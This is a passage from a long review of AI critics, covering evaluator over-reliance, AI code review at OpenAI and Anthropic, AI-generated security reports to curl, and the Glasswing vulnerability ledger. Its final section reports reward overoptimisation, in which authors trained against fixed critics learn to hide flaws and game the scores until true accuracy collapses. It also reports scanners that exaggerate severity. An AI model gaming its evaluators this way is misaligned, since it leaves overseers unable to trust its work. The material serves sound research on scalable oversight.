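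Ryu and colleagues then tried the critic on other kinds of work, comparing it with its untrained base model.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from Nature-family journals | 34.0% → 76.3% | 30.0% → 49.7% | 22.7% → 58.7% |
| Code review | 7.7% → 8.3% | 8.9% → 17.0% | 7.2% → 10.5% |
| Legal contracts | 13.7% → 14.7% | 15.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 20.1% |

The improvement on other scientific papers is large. On Kumar's code-review benchmark and on contracts, the critic found about twice as many of the listed problems, but more than 80% of its points still matched nothing on the list. Some of the gain may come from writing longer reviews. PaperCritic's reviews of ICLR papers were about 50% longer than the base model's, and the tests on other work set no word limit. Training on papers seems to teach the critic to look for problems in general, but it is still a weak code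 reviewer.

### Choosing a reward

When work has a reliable answer key, as mathematics with numerical answers does, the easiest reward to compute is whether the critic's verdict on an answer matches the key. This reward suits a critic that decides which pieces a person should check, because a wrong explanation does limited harm there. The training set should contain about as many wrong answers as right ones. If evaluators will read the critic's explanations, its claims need some further check.

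The revision reward suits code with good tests when the aim is working code. Developers should measure how much of the revision the author copied from the critique, and either forbid the critic to write code or choose tasks the critic can't finish alone. For essays and plans, the judge has to see the critique and both drafts, or the critic will be rewarded for improvements it didn't cause.

Claim checking works well for proofs, summaries and arguments whose flaws a reader can confirm from the text and its sources. It needs a second reward for detecting flaws, because a critic could otherwise avoid making false claims by reporting nothing. DeepSeek multiplies the two rewards. Claim checking works less well for claims such as "this result will not replicate", which the checking model can't confirm by reading.

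For research papers and contracts, which can have many separate problems, scoring the critic against a reference list of problems rewards it for finding more than one. Several independent reviewers, including people, should write the list, and a valid point that isn't on it should still count toward the critic's precision. Before relying on the trained critic, developers should have experts grade a sample of its points that match nothing on the list. Those points will include the worst flaws it made up and any real ones it found that the reviewers missed.

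## Showing critiques to human evaluators

Even a good critique can make an evaluator's verdict worse if the evaluator believes its false claims or stops looking for flaws the critique missed. Evaluation designers therefore have to decide whether people judge the work before or after reading the critique, how many claims they see, what information accompanies each claim, and who settles disputes.

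### Nine ways to help a fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

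The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for 475 people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers used these harder sentences to compare ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table covers seven of the nine kinds of help.

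| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
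| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people search results with quotes was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the highest figure for any group, but they did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people accept a wrong claim that they would have rejected, or never have believed, on their own. It happened even though the display warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

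The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without assistance. Seeing quotes no longer helped them on the harder sentences, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that helps new evaluators therefore needs testing again once they have experience.

### AI feedback to conference reviewers

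The largest trial took place at ICLR 2025, where the AI criticised peer reviews rather than the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private comments on it. The comments pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

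Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The comparison slightly favours the feedback, because the system posted nothing on 2,692 reviews that were selected for feedback but that it classed as already good enough. Even assuming reviewers revised none of the selected reviews without comments, they revised 22.4% of all selected reviews.

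Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, so the figure doesn't describe the average reviewer. Papers in the feedback group were accepted more often, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

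The trial has no figures for accuracy or over-reliance, because nobody established which criticisms of the papers were correct. In one example, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question is more specific, but it may not be more important to the paper. Reviewers adopted fewer than a fifth of the AI's comments, so they didn't follow it automatically, but they may have ignored many comments without checking them.

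### Weighing the help against the harm

Whether critiques help evaluators depends on how often the critiques are right and what the evaluators would have decided without them. In a hypothetical example, evaluators judge whether each of 100 programs is acceptable, and the critiques are right about 80 of them.

| | Evaluator follows the critique | Evaluator doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique right | 72 correct verdicts | 8 wrong verdicts |
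| Critique wrong | 12 wrong verdicts | 8 correct verdicts |

The evaluators reach 72 + 8 = 80 correct verdicts. Suppose a similar group without critiques reaches 70, with 56 on the 80 programs where the critique is right and 14 on the 20 where it is wrong. Showing critiques then adds 72 − 56 = 16 correct verdicts on the 80 programs and loses 14 − 8 = 6 on the 20, for a net gain of 10. The group without critiques would also misjudge 6 of the 20, so the critiques caused only half of the 12 wrong verdicts in the bottom row.

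More generally, if the critique is right with probability a,

net benefit = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

where the gain is the rise in accuracy when the critique is right, and the loss is the fall when it is wrong. Here the gain is 16/80 = 0.2 and the loss is 6/20 = 0.3, so the benefit disappears if the critique is right only 60% of the time. It can also disappear if some mistakes are more costly. If each verdict that the critique spoils does three times as much harm as a corrected one does good, the balance is 16 − 18 = −2.

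Evaluators who saw the critiques reached 80 correct verdicts, more than they reached unaided, but following the critique every time would have produced the same number. An organiser should therefore compare assisted evaluators with both unaided evaluators and the critiques alone.

Some studies count over-reliance in ways that exaggerate it. *AI Knows Best?* counts every wrong answer that people gave when the AI was wrong.

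In that study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of such questions, and crowd workers on 75.5%. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but a control group made significantly fewer of these errors, which is better evidence that the AI misled people.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it had low confidence on, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, although the second figure was not statistically significant. This difference shows only that wrong suggestions helped less, though Xu and colleagues describe it as over-reliance.

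*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, also found a favourable result. Correct AI recommendations made more verdicts right than incorrect ones made wrong, though people still relied on the AI somewhat too much across the legal requirements they checked.

### Judging before or after reading

Reading the critique first can narrow an evaluator's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted flaws, either alone or starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from its reviews kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. They found a median of 50% of the planted flaws, the same as developers working alone. They also reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly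 minor. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the developer has submitted their own.

A trial with doctors gives less support for this order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who first wrote their own answers scored 75% on those answers and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

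This may be because a clinician has to choose among a few diagnoses, and an early list of candidates helps with that. A code reviewer has to search a whole program, and an early list can draw attention away from the rest of it. When the number of flaws is unknown, it is therefore safer to have evaluators record a verdict and their own list of flaws before they see the critique. This also shows how often the critique changes a correct verdict to a wrong one.

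The critic should not see the evaluator's first verdict, because it may repeat that opinion, which can look like independent confirmation. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so.

Judging code before seeing the AI's critique is less convenient. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at WirelessCar, developers generally preferred an AI review at the start to one they could request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which arrangement found more bugs.

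Evaluators may also reach better verdicts simply by looking at the work again, without any critique. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) plans a trial to separate this effect from that of the critique. Fifty students would lock in their own reviews, then either read AI feedback or continue unaided for the same length of time. The researchers would count the major flaws found, the false major concerns, and the changes that made a judgement worse.

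### How many claims to show

At ICLR, reviewers who revised their reviews adopted a larger share of the AI's comments when they received fewer of them. Reviews that got comments received three or four on average, after one of the system's models had removed nitpicks. Thakkar and colleagues didn't assign the number of comments at random, so weaker reviews may have attracted more comments, and those comments may have been harder to act on.

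Showing fewer claims also leaves out some real flaws. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they saw eight critiques than when they saw four. Those summaries were short, so people could check each claim quickly, but checking eight claims about a research paper might take all the time available.

It is reasonable to start by showing evaluators the three or four most serious claims and letting them open the rest. The order of the claims also matters. Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to favour the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct. An organiser can test for this by randomising the order and checking whether evaluators accept a claim more often when it comes first.

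### Evidence and confidence scores

The DeepMind results favour showing evaluators evidence without a verdict. The evidence might be the relevant lines of code and an input that makes the program fail, or two passages in a paper that contradict each other. A critique has to state the suspected flaw, so it can't omit its conclusion entirely, but it can leave out an overall score and a persuasive case for rejection.

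Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which work people should check. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the rest. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw search results and quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result. Some raters in the second group had taken part before, so practice may explain part of their advantage.

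This method fails if the AI is often confidently wrong. When Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on nine sets of questions, leaving out one that was too easy for the AI, the best method scored 69.3% and the AI alone scored 68.9%. On questions about detecting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Organisers can also prompt evaluators to think before they accept a claim. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People spotted errors most accurately with a prompt about assumptions, and significantly more accurately than with a "what if" prompt. But neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt, so this is weak evidence for adding one.

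### Settling disputes

If an evaluator and a critic disagree about whether a program crashes, someone can run it. For disputes that no test can settle, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde et al., 2026) proposes that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. A second evaluator would check whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the critic understood the work, and whether the flaw is serious enough to affect the decision. An editor or area chair (the person who oversees a paper's reviews) would then settle disagreements. A claim that remains in doubt could receive less weight.

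Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a rating, of one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 8 means accept, and 5 and 6 are just below and just above the acceptance threshold. All four researchers found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and two of them never consulted the paper.

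The shared critique may have drawn the four raters' ratings towards the middle, as Wang and colleagues suggest. But the study used one paper and one critique, and no comparison group read a different critique or none. The original reviewers were different people, and their ratings date from after the paper's authors had replied to them. Either difference could have produced the narrower spread, and four other raters might have disagreed more.

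The closer agreement also doesn't show that the new ratings were more accurate, since nobody knows the correct rating for this paper. If three evaluators judge a paper independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 78% of the time. If all three instead copy a critique that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

Majority voting can still improve accuracy when raters all receive the same help. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the same search results and quotes were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote on the harder sentences, so they evidently still made many different mistakes. To preserve these differences, an organiser can collect raters' verdicts separately before showing them the critique, then give the person who settles disputes both these verdicts and the ones raters reached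 after reading it.

### Finding evaluators who have stopped checking

The most direct test of over-reliance is to plant false claims among the critic's real ones and count how many an evaluator accepts. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a similar test of AI suggestions. Participants could earn a bonus for listing up to twenty plausible uses, and an AI assistant offered them twenty suggestions, ten of which were impossible. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in each participant's final list. They paid everyone the full bonus afterwards, so nobody lost money by accepting the planted suggestions.

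Planted false criticisms have to be believable but clearly wrong when someone checks, such as a claim that a paper omits a baseline that is in its appendix. Some planted claims should be true, because an evaluator who rejects everything would pass a test with only false claims. Organisers should tell evaluators in advance that some claims are tests, and remove the affected ratings before using the data to train a model.

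Ten planted false claims are enough to catch an evaluator who accepts everything, but not to reliably identify one who has become only somewhat careless. An evaluator who accepts 40% of false claims still has a 17% chance of accepting two or fewer of the ten, and two is the average for a more careful evaluator who accepts 20%. Detecting a gradual decline takes more planted claims, spread over weeks.

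Tufano and colleagues also gave developers reviews that listed every planted flaw, presented as the work of an AI. The developers kept nearly all of these comments but saved no time, apparently because they still had to check each one against the code. Even an evaluator who checks every claim can stop looking for other flaws. An organiser can test for this by removing a correct claim about a serious flaw from the critique, then seeing whether evaluators find that flaw as often as people who never saw a critique.

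## AI code review in everyday use

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run AI reviewers on nearly all of their own code changes and sell these reviewers to other developers. Both have published figures on how the reviewers perform in daily use, though each company is describing its own product.

OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. More than 80% of the reactions people leave on its comments are positive.

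Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a slower system. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check the bugs to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, and a person still decides whether to approve the change. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system reports problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

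### What the makers' figures count

A developer may change the code after a comment even when there was no bug. Renaming a variable or adding a redundant check can be quicker than disputing the comment, especially at OpenAI, where developers often have Codex, the company's coding model, make the change. The figure also leaves out valid comments that developers ignore.

Anthropic's figure of less than 1% is probably a lower limit on the share of false findings, because engineers can ignore a false finding without marking it. If they marked only one in ten, the true share could be close to 10%. The share of changes that receive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but any reviewer that comments often would produce such a rise, whether or not the comments were useful.

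Individual cases are more convincing, though they don't show how often the reviewer helps. At Anthropic, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer later said they would not have caught it. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix. That is a more direct measure of a reviewer's purpose, but they give no figure or comparison group.

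OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. In a separate test, they measured how many known bugs the reviewer found as they reduced its computation. It found many of the severe bugs with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, but the share of bugs it found fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The test could not detect these because it included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

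### Reading the repository and running the code

An AI reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess how the rest of the code behaves, so it can miss bugs and raise false alarms. If a function starts returning an empty value when a search fails, the change may look harmless even though code in another file crashes on an empty value. The reviewer may also complain that a function never checks its input when the code that calls it has already done so. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can read the related code in both cases.

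A critic that can run the code can test whether a suspected bug is real. If the suspected bug is a crash, the critic can write an input that should trigger it, and drop the claim if the program doesn't crash. If it does, the developer can reproduce the crash with that input, which takes much less effort than checking an explanation.

Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could read the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Special training improved it further. They added the two abilities together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic gives one example of a bug found by reading beyond the changed lines. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, its AI reviewer noticed an older bug in neighbouring code that wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation.

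Independent evidence from Kumar's benchmark seems at first to contradict this, because all eight models did worse with more context. Kumar gave them the changed lines with a short summary, then added surrounding code, then outlines of the tests. No model found more than 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. On issues that depend on surrounding code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when that code was included. Kumar therefore recommends showing models only the change.

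That advice probably doesn't apply to a reviewer with tools. Kumar's prompts contained only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, selected in advance, and the models could not run anything or open another file to look up a missing detail. Several of the models were also small or already old. The benchmark still shows that pasting extra code into a prompt can make a review worse.

### Why makers accept lower recall

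Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends 5 minutes checking a review comment, and another 10 on needless edits if it is a false alarm. If a real bug would take two hours to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule will report an uncertain but serious bug and leave out most small ones.

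The formula leaves out the risk that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. This risk is greater when bugs are rare. OpenAI therefore gave up some recall when it deployed the reviewer. Teams can still instruct the reviewer in writing to report only the most critical faults, as many findings as possible, or something in between. A team working on a payment system might reasonably choose more alarms than one working on a research notebook.

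OpenAI's caution has a drawback, since a reviewer that reports less will more often leave no comments on flawed code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Security reports to curl

A team that uses an AI critic on its own code spends its own time checking false alarms, and it can set the critic to flag fewer problems. When someone sends a security report to another project, the people who maintain that project's code have to check it.

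The maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, have received both bad and good AI-written bug reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project offered rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. It confirmed 87 and paid over $100,000 for them. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had identified a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, as AI-written reports arrived in large numbers.

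The rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a one-in-twenty chance of success was worth more than $50 to its sender. In OpenAI's formula, the sender received a share of the benefit, while the maintainers had to check the reports and deal with the false alarms. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes Stenberg on a week in January 2026 that began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after much work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

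According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. In March 2026 the reports improved sharply. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, gives a confirmation rate of 15–16%, with almost every report now involving AI. In an informal poll, people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but ending the rewards also removed a reason to send bad reports, and curl's figures cannot separate the two effects.

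The better reports brought more work for curl's maintainers. By May they were receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate. At 15 reports a month with 5% confirmed, they would have had fewer than one vulnerability to fix and about 14 other reports to assess. At 30 a month with 15% confirmed, they have four or five vulnerabilities and about 25 other reports. Each confirmed vulnerability needs a patch, a search for when the bug entered the code, and a public advisory.

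Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* covers the project's decision to accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities

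Curl also asked for AI reports. Its maintainers already used several AI reviewers and scanners, as Stenberg mentioned in *Daniel's week* (June 2026). In late October the project joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code for security flaws. On 5 November the scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg lists the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

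| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. Forty-one reports gave the maintainers something to fix, but 36 of those wrongly claimed a vulnerability. A count of reports that led to a change would not show that these claims were wrong. The completely wrong report advised replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

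Curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability, which explains some of the rejections. Stenberg also describes the scanner's findings as more theoretical than the problems users report, and says some are unlikely to cause trouble. The scanner could show that the code misbehaved, but it was bad at judging whether this mattered. Stenberg notes that human reporters have the same weakness. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this minor.

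### Anthropic's ledger of security flaws

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to use its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results for open-source projects, which showed these totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
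| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The dashboard also includes a ledger with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to send 193. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity called the result a staggering failure.

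The criticism is partly right, but 217 is too low a count of the fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's reading with the dashboard and pointed to its larger figure of 629, which counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Many of those reports were recent, as the ledger gained 4,613 entries between September and November.

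Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the duplicates as cases where Anthropic found the same bug twice, whereas Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates still made work for maintainers, because Anthropic had sent them many of these reports before it noticed the repetition.

The dashboard's most favourable number, a true positive rate of 94.2%, covers only the findings that security firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. The 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity contrasts this rate with curl's results. The project had by then assessed 25 of the scanner's reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The two figures measure different things, because the firms checked whether findings were real and gave priority to severe ones, while curl received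 mostly minor findings and decided whether they counted as vulnerabilities under its own rules.

Claude's severity ratings are harder to defend. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers have graded only some of the findings, so the two percentages may cover different sets. But curl's experience also suggests that the models exaggerate. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so each has a commercial reason to favour its own reading.

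### When confirming and fixing become the limit

Finding flaws is getting much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It has also confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

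OSS Scanner avoids this queue by sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, so the projects have to do the checking instead of paid security firms. In the spring, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. AI can also help with repairs. A few of the patches that the scanner suggested to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting to be fixed when Stenberg published the verdicts.

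Delay in fixing bugs is also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so maintainers can't count on it staying secret for months. From January 2027, they will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a severe flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. The company plans to make exceptions for flaws that can't be fixed in time, and the new deadlines won't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers.

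People who run critics on other projects' code can reduce that pressure by checking findings before they send them. Cornelißen's small service does this and includes a way to reproduce each flaw. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which by his count have fixed 80% of them, though this is a much smaller effort and he may have chosen easier cases. Senders can also agree on a pace with the maintainers, and projects can list what they don't count as a vulnerability so that a scanner can leave it out. Stenberg receives reports that run to hundreds of lines. He would like them to be shorter and to start with a paragraph in which a person explains the problem.

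## What happens when authors are trained against a critic

An author can get flawed work past a critic by trying again. Suppose a critic catches a flawed draft 72% of the time and an author submits five independent drafts, all flawed. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. To bring this down to 5%, the critic would have to catch 99% of flawed drafts, or 99.9% if the author submits fifty.

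The author doesn't need to know how the critic works. Someone who keeps revising a paper until an AI reviewer stops objecting is selecting in much the same way. The calculation depends on the drafts being independent. If all five drafts contain the same flaw and the critic always responds to it in the same way, the chance stays at 28%.

Selecting drafts that pass the critic also favours sound ones, so it can improve the work. If half of an author's drafts are sound and the critic passes all the sound ones, 78% of the drafts that pass are sound. But if the task is so hard that only 5% of drafts are sound, this share drops to 16%.

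### From choosing drafts to changing the author

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times and stores the result in the author's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. After training, the author mostly writes the kind of draft that passes, rather than producing one by chance.

In a hypothetical example, 40% of an author's drafts are sound at first, 50% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a hidden one. The critic passes 90% of the sound drafts, 10% of those with the obvious flaw and all of those with the hidden flaw. This could happen if the hidden flaw is leaving out an awkward result, which gives the critic less to criticize. In each round, the author learns to reproduce the mix of drafts that passed.

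| Rounds of training | Sound | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Drafts the critic passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| 2 | 76% | 1% | 23% | 91% |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 94% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 97% |

The critic's approval rises throughout training, but the share of sound work rises and then falls. The first two rounds remove nearly all the obvious flaws. After that, the only difference training can act on is that work with hidden flaws passes slightly more often than sound work, so each further round increases the share of work with hidden flaws.

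Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this shape at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised authors against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

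They measured how far an author had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and old outputs. When the author wrote n responses and the small model picked the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the small model's errors take over. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held when they tried 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d).

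Random scoring errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, about half of any gain in the score is real, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. A fall requires a different pattern of errors, such as the scorer consistently overrating one kind of bad work. These results come from old GPT-3 models, and a model also produced the "true" scores, so the exact curves may not carry over to people's judgements.

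### Two fixed scorers that failed

Two experiments from October 2026 show the same failure in newer systems. The scorer in each produces only a number, with no written critique, so these experiments are about critics as training signals, not critiques that people read.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained an author to propose changes to how language models are built and trained. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on a high-end chip, and the researchers estimated that testing all of them would cost over $16 million. So they had GPT-6-sol, which stayed unchanged throughout, predict each proposal's result from a list of 100 real experiments, and used the prediction as the reward. The list stayed fixed in one run, while in the other the researchers paused several times to test some of the author's highest-rated proposals and added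 the results to the list.

To check the predictions, the researchers tested the author's proposals in groups of four. The table shows how often a prediction was right about whether a proposal would do better or worse than its group's average. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Training step | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

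By step 128, 55% of the proposals that the fixed-list predictions favoured were below average for their group, up from 18%, so training had become more likely to encourage a below-average proposal than a better one.

The two runs used the same list until the first update, which came after step 16, so the gap of 0.10 in the first row is probably chance. That makes the gap of 0.13 at step 64 unconvincing by itself. A second comparison is stronger because it applied both lists to the same proposals. At step 128, the original list ranked 44% of proposal pairs correctly, and the updated list ranked 61% correctly.

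The other scorer failed completely. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) trained a small author model that refines a whole answer at once instead of writing it word by word. One task was to combine four given numbers to make 24. A numerical critic estimated the chance that a half-finished answer would turn out right, and training adjusted the author model to raise that estimate.

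When the researchers trained the author against a frozen critic, the critic's average score on the training problems rose from about 3 to over 80, while the author's true success rate on the same problems fell from 78% to 0%. The scores are log-odds, so a 3 already means roughly 95% confidence. In a second run, they refitted the critic after every update, using the author's latest answers and a program that checked them. That author finished with 57.5% accuracy on new problems, compared with 0.5% for the author trained against the frozen critic.

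The frozen critic's estimates had correlated strongly with the real outcomes beforehand (0.93), and starting with a better frozen critic didn't prevent the collapse. A high score on a fixed test set is therefore poor evidence that a critic will hold up when an author is trained against it. This is an extreme case, though, because the method calculates which small change to the answer would raise the critic's score the most. An author that learns only from whether its finished drafts passed has much less information to exploit.

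### Written critiques go stale

A critic's feedback can become less useful as the author improves, even if the author never learns to fool the critic. Early in training, a useful critique may point out that the author left out half of the task. Later the author's mistakes are subtler, and a critic that still gives the early advice is unhelpful or misleading. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this critic staleness in *No More Stale Feedback*.

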